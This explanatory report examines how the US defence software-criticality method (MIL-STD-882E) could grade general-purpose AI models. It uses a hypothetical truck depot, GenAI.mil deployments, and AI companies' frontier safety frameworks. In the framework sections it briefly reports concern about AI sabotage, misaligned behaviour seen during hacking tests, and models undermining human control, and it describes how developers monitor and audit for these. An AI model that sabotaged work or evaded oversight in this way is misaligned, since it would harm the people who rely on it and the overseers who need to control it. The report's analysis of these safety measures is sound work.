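# Assigning safety criticality to general-purpose AI models whose roles and hazards depend on deployment

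## How defence software is given a criticality grade

A criticality grade sets how much assurance work a piece of software needs, based on the harm it could contribute to. A project cannot analyse every line of code in an aircraft as closely as the lines that move its control surfaces, so it needs an orderly way to identify the code that needs the closest analysis. US defence programmes use the method in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard practice better known as MIL-STD-882E. It covers systems, products, equipment and infrastructure from design to disposal, and its section 4.4 deals with software.

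The method suits software written for one job. A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, is an AI model trained broadly enough for others to build it into many products for many tasks. The provider is the organisation that trains the model and supplies it to others, and the integrator is the one that builds it into a particular system and decides what it may do there. An integration is one model in one system, together with its instructions, tools, permissions, safeguards and human roles. Whether anyone can grade a general-purpose model, and whether the provider or the integrator should do it, depends on what an analyst has to know before assigning a grade.

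### Control in place of probability

For most hazards, the defence method rates risk by pairing the severity of a mishap with its probability. A mishap is an unintended event that causes death, injury, damage or environmental harm, and a hazard is a condition that could lead to one. Probability runs from A (frequent) to E (improbable, which generally means less than one in a million), with F for hazards that designers have removed. A catastrophic mishap is a high risk if its probability is frequent (coded 1A) and a medium risk if it is improbable (1E).

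The probability of failure is harder to estimate for software than for hardware. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will seize from the record of similar pumps. A software fault is present in every copy of the program from the start and does harm whenever the triggering input arrives. The Department of Defense says that estimating how likely a single software function is to fail is "difficult at best" and cannot be based on past records, because most software is specific to one application and hardware reliability methods do not apply to it.

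So the department replaced probability with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware, which an analyst can usually establish from the design before anyone has run the code. The resulting grade is not an estimate of risk. Its table looks much like the hardware risk table, and the department's guidance warns against confusing the two. A low number in the hardware table can mean that the design is unacceptable, while in the software table it means that the project must put more resources into analysis and testing.

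### From a hazard to a grade

Analysts first identify the system's hazards by examining its hardware, software, interfaces (including those with people), intended use and operating environment. They also draw on mishap records and experience with similar systems. They record the hazards in a tracking system that stays open for the life of the programme. They then use a functional hazard analysis to identify the software functions that could cause, contribute to or influence those hazards, and link each function to the module of code that performs it. Each function gets its own grade, so one piece of software can contain functions with different grades.

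In a hypothetical example, software in an engine test cell shuts a fuel valve when pressure in the fuel line gets too high. The hazard is excess pressure, and the mishap is a burst line and a fire.

The analyst first assigns the mishap's worst credible result to one of four severity categories. The result needs to meet only one of a category's criteria to qualify.

| Severity category | Injury or illness | Environmental harm | Monetary loss |
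|---|---|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
| 2, critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible but significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3, marginal | Injury or illness costing one or more work days | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
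| 4, negligible | Injury or illness costing no work days | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

A fire in the test cell could kill a technician, so the valve software falls under category 1. The scale has no higher category, so a mishap that kills one person is in the same category as one that kills a thousand.

Next comes the software control category, or SCC, which has five steps.

| SCC | Name | What the software does |
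|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls safety-significant hardware, with no planned means for a person or mechanism to detect trouble and step in before the mishap |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in; or displays information on which an operator must immediately take a predetermined action |
| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or other control entity must complete; or produces safety-critical information for critical decisions. In both cases redundant, independent mechanisms guard against each hazardous condition |
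| 4 | Influential | Produces safety-related information for an operator's decisions, though avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting |
| 5 | No safety impact | Has no control over safety-significant hardware and neither supplies nor carries safety-significant information |

Software that does not control hardware can still rank high. A display that an operator must act on at once belongs in category 2, alongside software that controls hardware directly, because an operator who sees a wrong or late display may fail to prevent a mishap.

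The Department of Defense defines the control category by how autonomous a software function is, how much authority it has and how far redundant mechanisms can absorb its faults, all judged "in context with its system behavior". If the valve software acts alone, and the line can burst before anything else could respond, the software belongs in category 1. If there is also a mechanical relief valve that works independently and has time to open, the software moves to category 2. It falls in category 3 if it only sends a request to close the valve, a technician must complete the command, and redundant gauges and relief valves cover each way the pressure could build. If engineers only consult its pressure trends when they plan the next test, it belongs in category 4. The code that reads the sensor could be identical in all four arrangements, so an analyst who had only the code could not choose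 among the categories.

The analyst uses both numbers to look up the software criticality index (SwCI), which is the criticality grade. It runs from 1, the most critical, to 5, which means not safety-related.

| | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCC 1 | SwCI 1 | SwCI 1 | SwCI 3 | SwCI 4 |
| SCC 2 | SwCI 1 | SwCI 2 | SwCI 3 | SwCI 4 |
| SCC 3 | SwCI 2 | SwCI 3 | SwCI 4 | SwCI 4 |
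| SCC 4 | SwCI 3 | SwCI 4 | SwCI 4 | SwCI 4 |
| SCC 5 | SwCI 5 | SwCI 5 | SwCI 5 | SwCI 5 |

The relief valve in the test cell is useful, but it leaves the software at SwCI 1 because the top two cells of the catastrophic column hold the same grade. To reach SwCI 2, the designers must both take the last step of the command away from the software and add the redundant safeguards. Low severity never takes a function out of the scheme. A function whose worst mishap causes no lost workdays is still graded SwCI 4, unless it falls in control category 5, the only category that leads to SwCI 5.

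The standard's wording is inconsistent in at least one place. Control category 4 covers information of a "safety-related" nature, and elsewhere the standard applies that term only to marginal and negligible mishaps. But the matrix includes a cell for category 4 with a catastrophic mishap. That cell could never apply unless analysts read "safety-related" more loosely there.

### The work that a grade requires

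Each SwCI has a level of rigor, which is the set of analyses and tests that the programme must carry out. If the programme omits or does not finish these tasks, it must record a risk at a level that depends on that SwCI.

| SwCI | Level-of-rigor tasks | Risk recorded if the tasks are missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; carry out in-depth safety-specific testing | High |
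| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; carry out in-depth safety-specific testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; carry out in-depth safety-specific testing | Medium |
| 4 | Carry out safety-specific testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have assessed the function as not safety-related | None |

Only the top grade therefore requires analysis of the code itself. The mandatory text adds little to these short descriptions. Optional guidance suggests code walkthroughs, independent reviews, tests with out-of-bounds inputs, tests of failure modes, and full regression testing, which means rerunning the whole test suite after a change. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) complains that the standard does little to define specific mitigation strategies for each level of risk, and proposes borrowing from ISO 26262,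 the road-vehicle standard, which has its own grades, called automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs). The department's definition of software includes commercial products as well as new code, and a companion handbook gives advice on bought-in software.

The last column of the table describes a decision, and a programme can use the software without doing the missing work if a named official accepts the risk on record. Suppose the test-cell team has no analysis of its SwCI 1 code. The Department of Defense requires the team to document a high contribution to system risk and take it to the program manager, the official responsible for the system. The manager must then either find the resources for the missing tasks or prepare a formal risk assessment so that the proper authority can accept a high risk. That authority must accept the risk before the system exposes anyone to it, and a representative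 of the users must formally concur when the risk is high or serious.

After finishing the tasks, the team still has to use the evidence they produced to judge the risk of any defects it has found. The optional guidance rates this risk by how many safeguards remain to prevent a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is high if the defect can lead directly to such a mishap or leaves no independent interlock to prevent one. It is serious if one working interlock or human action remains, medium if two remain, and low if three remain.

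Organisations inside the department may replace the tables with their own with formal approval, but under the guidance a replacement matrix should require at least as much work as the original. A current example is the Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), the local rulebook of an Air Force test organisation. Its software control categories run from A to E. A "serious" software risk counts as high and goes to the commander of the whole complex for a decision, whereas a "serious" risk under the general risk table counts as medium and goes to the head of a group or division. Software with no safety impact ranks as low risk and needs only a statement to that effect. Two defence organisations can therefore grade the same function differently, so comparing their grades requires knowing which table each one used.

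### The edition in force, and the missing AI guidance

The tables above come from the May 2012 text of the standard. The edition in force in December 2026 is that text with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue of standards, lists Change 1 as active and most current. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex was still using Change 1 in May 2026, and its comparison with the parent standard shows that the control categories still run from 1 to 5.

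Change 1 concerned the protection of civilians. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in the Pentagon briefing *MIL-STD-882E*, tie it to the department's action plan on civilian harm. It added no AI guidance. A few weeks after its release, Green (2023), speaking for himself in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, told a defence industry conference that the standard contained no AI guidance.

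In January 2021 the Air Force's Materiel Command drafted MIL-STD-882F, a successor to MIL-STD-882E, with a cover letter that called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking". The letter argued that software hazard analysis had always assumed software was deterministic, giving the same output for the same input, and that this assumption no longer held. Green reports that the draft brought AI into the software safety process and defined some safety tasks for contractors. The parts that would have produced a grade, an AI criticality matrix and an "Artificial Intelligence Criticality Index", were still under development.

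The draft did not become a standard. In February 2021 defence standardisation officials decided to set up a joint working group to consider the wider question of whether to revise MIL-STD-882E, cancel it and adopt a civilian standard, or replace parts of it with references to civilian standards. By October 2024, according to DeLuca and Vega, a technical team had compiled 62 gaps in the current text and begun taking them to the voting members. If the group recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approved it, the Air Force would prepare 882F in increments, with an 882G to follow. AI has been on the list of possible additions since at least August 2023, but no edition in force includes it.

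Guidance for AI has instead developed alongside the standard. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, describe an introductory online course from the Defense Acquisition University that combines Change 1 with separate level-of-rigor guidance for machine learning and includes a lesson on a criticality index for AI functions. Green summarises guidelines by the Navy engineer Bruce Nagy, which offer fourteen level-of-rigor tasks across requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. The number of tasks a developer applies depends on how much confidence is needed in the AI function. The worked example is a pair of delivery robots and their route planners, and Green's talk also includes a surveillance tower whose software detects and tracks people and vehicles. In each of these systems, an AI component has a stated job, so the older method needs new tasks but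 can keep its structure.

### Four things the method takes for granted

The method assumes that the software's function has been defined. A level of rigor is meant to give confidence that a function "will perform as required", so someone must have written down the requirements. For the fuel valve, these are a pressure, a response time and a closed valve. Testers can check all three, and an analyst can say what counts as failure.

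It also assumes a defined system. The Department of Defense defines a system as an organisation of hardware, software, people, data and services that performs "a designated function within a stated environment with specified results". The control category depends on that arrangement, so the department tells engineers to re-evaluate the categories of older software functions when those functions join a larger system of systems.

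Grading also requires a list of mishaps, since the severity column comes from it. The list need not be perfect, because the programme must assess any new hazards that experience in the field reveals and have the revised risk accepted. But the analysts start from an intended use and an operating environment, which keep the list short enough for a team to work through.

Finally, the analyst must know whether a person or mechanism can intervene. Control categories 1, 2 and 3 differ mostly in this respect. The standard calls the intervention "predetermined", meaning that someone has planned how to detect the trouble and what to do about it, and has checked that there is time. A person who happens to be nearby does not qualify. Even a properly assigned operator is a limited safeguard. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex estimates the probability of human error in safety-critical work at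 between 0.001 and 0.1, so its analysts may not claim a mishap probability lower than level C where a human action is a principal safeguard.

The designers of a test cell can supply all four items from their drawings and operating procedures. An integrator putting a general-purpose model into a particular machine may be able to do the same, but a provider releasing that model to unknown customers cannot.

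## One model in five roles, and where the method stops working

Suppose an army truck depot uses the same general-purpose model, unmodified, in five places, and a safety engineer has to grade each use. The mishap she fears is a loaded truck that fails to stop and kills someone, so the severity is catastrophic wherever the model has anything to do with brakes.

In the office, the model drafts the depot's newsletter. In the workshop, it reads each truck's service history and suggests extra maintenance steps. A technician may ignore them without risk, because the approved manual already covers everything the brakes need. At the gate, it summarises brake-sensor logs for the officer who decides whether a truck may leave. The officer also has results from a brake-testing machine, a separate pressure test and an inspector's own measurements. In the cab, it displays a warning that brake pressure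 is failing, and the driver must pull the emergency brake at once. In one experimental truck, it controls the brakes, and neither the driver nor any device can intervene.

The matrix gives these grades. The two right-hand columns show how they would change if the worst credible result were less serious.

| Role | Control category | SwCI, catastrophic | SwCI, critical | SwCI, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
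| Drafts a newsletter | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Suggests optional maintenance steps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Informs the decision to release a truck, alongside independent checks | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Displays a warning that demands immediate action | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Controls the brakes with no possible intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The newsletter gets SwCI 5 because the model controls no hardware and supplies nothing that anyone's safety depends on. That holds only while the newsletter covers topics like retirements and parking. The Department of Defense excludes software from category 5 even if it only transports safety-significant data, so the newsletter would no longer qualify if an issue carried a recall notice for brake hoses.

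The workshop role is harder to classify. Even if a technician can safely ignore the suggestions, the severity can be catastrophic, because a technician who follows a wrong one could leave a brake line loose. The wording of category 4 covers only the case where the technician ignores a suggestion, since its test is whether the operator must act to avoid a mishap. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) take a stricter reading in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, a paper on Navy weapon systems. They treat category 3 as the safest category possible when software provides safety-critical information about a catastrophic hazard. On that reading, the engineer must either show that the suggestions are not safety-critical or grade them SwCI 2 and add the redundant checks that category 3 requires.

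At the gate, the model is assigned SwCI 2 because other equipment also checks for faults. The engineer has to show that these other checks would catch a leaking line as well as worn pads, and that they are independent of the model. If the brake-testing machine interprets its readings with the same model, both sources can be wrong for the same reason. If the depot drops the other checks, no row of the table quite fits. Category 2 describes displays that demand an immediate, predetermined action, while category 4 describes less serious information. Neither covers safety-critical information that has no backup and is used for a decision that isn't urgent. A cautious analyst would choose category 2, which leads to SwCI 1.

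The cab warning receives SwCI 1 because a missing or late warning lets the truck keep moving. The category assumes that the driver has time to respond. Read literally, the Department of Defense's explanatory note assumes that the time available does not exceed the time the operator needs, but the sensible reading is the reverse.

Direct control of the brakes is also SwCI 1. The matrix grades it differently from the cab warning only when the worst result is critical, and at that severity all five roles get different grades. The Army has been wary of giving AI direct control. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* presents a scale used by an Army aviation safety office, which runs from AI that assists a person to AI decisions that nobody can override. The office expected requests to release systems at every level except the last.

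So the same model needs no safety analysis in the office and an analysis of its code in the cab.

### One service, many offices

The depot is invented, but the US military has a real service with a similar range of uses. GenAI.mil, the AI platform of the Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War), opened to civilian staff, contractors and military personnel in December 2025. Its first model was Google's Gemini for Government, according to *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), a release from the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). In February 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for the platform in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that the department launched ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government there on 31 August 2026. The department describes ChatGPT Mil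 as a tool for document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

In the summer of 2025, the department awarded OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Anthropic's Claude was the only one of the four companies' models not yet on GenAI.mil in February 2026, and it was not among the three that the department listed there at the start of September.

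Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reports figures that James Mazol, a senior research official, gave in September. When the second Trump administration began, about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI, on purpose-built models from places such as the Air Force's research laboratory. By September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, roughly half a million of them almost every day. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a higher number from the same week, so officials are probably counting different things. Either way, a few commercial models now do work that was previously spread over many purpose-built models or not given to software.

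Some of that work is about as harmless as the newsletter. In June 2026 the CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, a search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, into GenAI.mil. The department also plans much more hazardous work. Its AI strategy of January 2026 lists seven priority projects (Department of War, 2026), and one of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools) for battle management. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a release from May 2026, covers eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, that are to deploy their AI on classified networks for warfighting, intelligence and office work. The release shows that the department wants the same few suppliers for both kinds of work, but it does not assign any model to any task, so it does not prove that one model both searches policy documents and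 helps to run a battle.

These deployments are graded by how sensitive their data may be. The department cleared GenAI.mil for Impact Level 5, which allows controlled unclassified information, and the May agreements cover Levels 6 and 7, for classified information. An Impact Level does not indicate who could get hurt. A newsletter for a secret unit might need a Level 6 network and still be SwCI 5, while brake software that handles no sensitive data could be SwCI 1.

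### What is missing when the model has no role

Nagy and Sivapragasam found no gap in the grading step itself, so the trouble does not come from AI as such. An analyst sets the severity, control category and SwCI of an AI function exactly as for any other function. Nobody can read a neural network the way an engineer reads code, but that difficulty arises later, when a team tries to do the work that a grade requires.

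Their worked example, again a pair of delivery robots, shows why. The robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient, and handing a package to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap. Near the destination, an image-recognition network takes over the steering and looks for the recipient's profile. An analyst can grade that network because its job, the robot it controls and the possible mishap are all specified. Without the robots and packages, the network would still recognise profiles, but the analyst could not tell what harm a mistake would do. The analyst has even less information about a provider's general-purpose model, because it has no single specified job.

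**The function comes from a prompt.** *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026), a briefing from the defence standards office, describes Agent Designer, a GenAI.mil tool that lets staff who cannot program build their own assistants by writing instructions in plain English. One example agent reads a contractor's proposal, checks whether the contractor did the required environmental testing, looks up how often the contractor's parts have failed and writes a risk report. There is no requirement to test the model against until someone writes those instructions, and that person can later change the function by editing a sentence.

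**Authority comes from tools and permissions.** Olness explains that these agents can connect to the War Data Platform, the department's central store of logistics, finance, personnel and readiness data. An agent inherits its user's permissions, so it may be able to query a dataset for one colleague but not for another. Those permissions govern what the model can look up. If the model is also given a tool that sends commands to equipment, its output can become actions instead of just advice.

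The category depends on working practice as much as on software. The depot's maintenance suggestions are in category 4 because the technician is free to ignore them. If a new workshop manager orders technicians to follow the suggestions without checking the manual, the category no longer fits, even though the model, prompt and tools are unchanged. A provider has no way to see such an order, or to know whether another customer has fitted an emergency brake.

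**Analysts cannot draw up a complete list of mishaps for a model on its own**, because it has no intended use or operating environment to base the list on. They could start with a wrong torque value, a wrong drug dose and a faulty line of code for a valve controller, but each new customer could add to the list. Rating the severity "catastrophic" because some use could surely kill a person would not settle the grade, and the same rating would apply to every general-purpose model. The depot's four brake-related roles all have catastrophic severity, but their grades range from SwCI 3 to SwCI 1.

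Safety engineers have seen a similar problem in systems with much more clearly defined uses than a chatbot. Mutuel shows a picture of a controller for several uncrewed vehicles and asks where the "system under analysis" is. The briefing concludes that existing hazard analyses may not suit AI systems that soldiers can use flexibly, and it recommends adding system theoretic process analysis (STPA). In STPA, analysts start with the losses that people want to avoid and map who or what controls each process. They then look for control actions that would be unsafe if omitted, taken at all, mistimed, or continued for too long or too short a time.

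STPA helps with accidents in which nothing has broken, such as when a correct brake warning arrives two seconds late. But it defines an unsafe action as one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and environment, so the analyst still needs to know the context. Mutuel does not present STPA as a complete solution.

For a model with a fixed job inside a fixed system, it may well be right to grade it the way engineers grade a spreadsheet or an operating system. Those products have no single function either, and engineers have built safety systems on them for decades. Each programme grades the functions its own system relies on. But a spreadsheet formula keeps doing the same calculation until somebody edits it, whereas anyone with access to a general assistant can give it a new job by typing a question after the safety engineer has finished grading it.

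### When the role changes in use

Suppose the depot's newsletter writer is a general chat assistant on the office network. The engineer, told that it was for newsletters and paperwork, graded it SwCI 5. Then a driver whose brake pedal feels soft asks it whether it is safe to drive the truck back to base. The model, instructions, tools and permissions have not changed, but its answer may now determine whether a truck with bad brakes goes out on the road.

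Category 5 no longer fits what the assistant is doing. Category 4 would fit only if nothing depended on the answer, and the driver is asking because something does. Category 3 would require redundant, independent checks, and there are none at the roadside. Category 2 is the closest fit, though imperfect, because nobody has specified an action for the driver to take. That puts the assistant at SwCI 1, while much the same decision, when planned for at the depot gate, is SwCI 2. Unplanned uses will often be rated more critical than planned ones, because a system gets credit under categories 2 and 3 for safeguards designed in advance.

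The change can also be less dramatic. Olness gives two requests that an engineer might make about microcircuits. In the simpler one, the engineer asks for a summary of a standard's thermal-shock testing requirements. The other draws on the War Data Platform to list every microcircuit bought in the last two years that failed the test, along with its supplier and some alternatives with better results. One person could make both requests in the same sitting. The first answer helps the engineer read the standard, while the second could influence which component goes into a piece of equipment. Olness warns that the AI may find false correlations in such data, for example by blaming a requirement in a standard for failures that a supply problem caused.

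The briefing holds the human user fully accountable for engineering decisions. It advises users to check the AI's citations, compare its summaries with the underlying data, and get a peer review before they change a standard or judge a contractor. A team that did all this every time would have something close to the independent checks of category 3. But these checks depend on habit, and a user with a quick question that does not seem related to safety has little reason to do them. The Department of Defense ranks procedures and training in the least effective group of safety measures, and says programmes should avoid relying on that group alone for catastrophic or critical hazards.

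An integrator can also try to keep the assistant within its role. GenAI.mil has a mode that restricts answers to the documents a user has uploaded. This limits the source of the answers more than their use, since a driver who uploads a brake manual will get answers about brakes. The depot could instead instruct the assistant to refuse any question about whether a vehicle is safe, but that refusal would then be a safeguard. The Department of Defense also counts software that a programme adds to mitigate a catastrophic hazard as safety-critical, so an engineer who graded the assistant SwCI 5 because of the refusal would have to grade the refusal too, and could not give it a 5.

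Doing this for one depot is feasible. By May 2026, though, staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, each with its own instructions and many with their own users and data. Most probably do nothing that could hurt anyone, but even SwCI 5 requires a safety engineer's assessment. The standard also applies only where a contract or solicitation requires it, which is unlikely for an agent that a clerk built in an afternoon. No safety office could review all the agents by hand. They run on far fewer models, which is one reason to ask whether the grade could be assigned to the model itself.

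## Grading a model by what it can do

The leading AI companies already grade their own models, and they can do it before a model has any customers. They assess how much harm the model could do, or help someone do, and compare the result with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Companies publish their thresholds in company-wide policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks because they cover "frontier" models, the most capable at the time.

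These frameworks deal with catastrophes. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the term covers harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A provider can test for such harms without knowing who will buy its model. For example, it can find out whether the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, much as a chemical company can find out whether a product explodes.

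### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What meets it | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Filter dangerous exchanges, exempt trusted users, pay outsiders to find weaknesses, guard the model against theft |
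| New chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | With the model, a well-funded team can do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses; advise policymakers on detecting such threats early |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on the system, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely | Report on the system's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring in place and the overall risk |
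| Automated research and development (R&D) | The model fully automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams; for now, Anthropic assesses this only for AI research | Log and analyse all critical AI development work, run security research projects, test its own safeguards harder, publish externally reviewed risk reports |

For these thresholds, Anthropic sets out its own plans and stricter recommendations for the whole industry. At CB-2, for instance, it recommends safeguards and security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably. It does not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer stopped to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

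The policy also has no fixed tests. Earlier editions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* were closer to a defence standard, with numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and a list of required controls for each. Under the May 2025 edition, the company could release a model if it was far enough below the thresholds for the ASL-2 safeguards to be appropriate, or if the stronger ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Anthropic had stopped fixing its tests in advance in October 2024, because predefined tests could miss new risks and its most accurate tests kept changing. In February 2026 it also stopped listing controls for future models, which it had found "overly rigid". It still uses the name ASL-3 for safeguards already in use.

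Anthropic now places a model at a level by making an argument. Its staff gather test results and other evidence and write a risk report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anyone who disputes one of these determinations has to address the whole argument, whereas a safety engineer who disputes an SwCI can point to a cell in a table.

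The automated R&D threshold has been especially hard to pin down. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at twice the earlier pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The earlier pace is the fastest Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

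Doubling the pace is a demanding test because progress compounds. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective scale of training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two years' progress in one year would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so an 18-fold increase would fall far short. In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady progress does not count, even if it would have slowed without AI tools. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

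### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets two capability levels in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI uses automated tests to look for signs that a model has reached a level, and can follow up with more detailed studies. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a Critical one needs them during development too.

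The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research, along with a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. The company designs its tests to raise an alert before a model reaches a level. When a model reaches one, the company protects it more tightly against theft and reviews a safety case before an external launch. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a document in which a developer argues, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it.

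### One model with two sets of access conditions

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had limited its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending critical software. On 9 June it released a successor in two forms, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. It released Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners and Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, to everyone.

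The June edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the release, shows how the company graded that model.

| Area | Some of the evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Studies run by people, and automated tests | Treated as having CB-1 abilities |
| New weapons | Tests in designing RNA and predicting how altered virus shells package their contents | Below CB-2, but "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" |
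| AI research | Research tasks, the trend across models, examples of staff use, outside testing by the evaluator METR | Well below Anthropic's human engineers, and on the expected trend |
| Sabotage by the model | Audits of its behaviour and study of its internal workings | Very low risk |
| Hacking | Tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, plus outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute | Far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best general release, and modestly ahead of Mythos Preview |

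In a close call, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below the CB-2 threshold, even though it thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Fable 5 has filters for requests that involve hacking, biology or chemistry, attempts to copy the model, or building rival frontier models. When a filter triggers, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said the filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Because of the filters, Fable 5 is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8, even though its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are identical to those of Mythos 5.

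Two of these filters did not follow from any of the four thresholds. The policy has no threshold for hacking, and the model was below the threshold for automated R&D. Anthropic restricted both kinds of work anyway, so a customer could not have predicted the access conditions from the thresholds alone.

Governments can also change those conditions. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, an archive page kept by a software vendor, Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June after a US export-control directive. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, dates Fable 5's return to July. Access to Fable 5 went from general to none and back to general within weeks, while its weights stayed the same.

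Anthropic has kept the two-form arrangement since. Its September *System Card* (2026), which covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again places the model at CB-1 and, "with some uncertainty", below CB-2. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from very low to low because incidents during hacking tests had made it less certain. In a test of the ability to run online influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored in the range for a higher tier of concern, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research have been able to apply for access to the latest Mythos since November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

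### Meeting a threshold with future models

The automated R&D threshold is an example of how loosely a capability grade can be tied to any particular model. In February 2026, before rewriting its policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the equivalent threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

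Outside reviewers had similar trouble. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had in mid-July. With access to extensive non-public data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. In an amended share prospectus filed the next day, the company said that it had itself met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true. The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so the company can be over the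 threshold while its newest released model is under it.

That may be sensible for a warning system, since a warning after the event is of little use. But it is awkward as a component grade, because an integrator who buys Mythos 5.2 and asks whether it is over the R&D threshold will get an answer about Anthropic's research programme.

Crossing the threshold also does not automatically stop a release. The policy commits Anthropic to delay its work only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The company can still choose to pause at other times. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and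 security measures could keep up.

### How outsiders scored the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The team, from SaferAI, adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It published a score, supporting quotations, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each company on each criterion.

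Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The team also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

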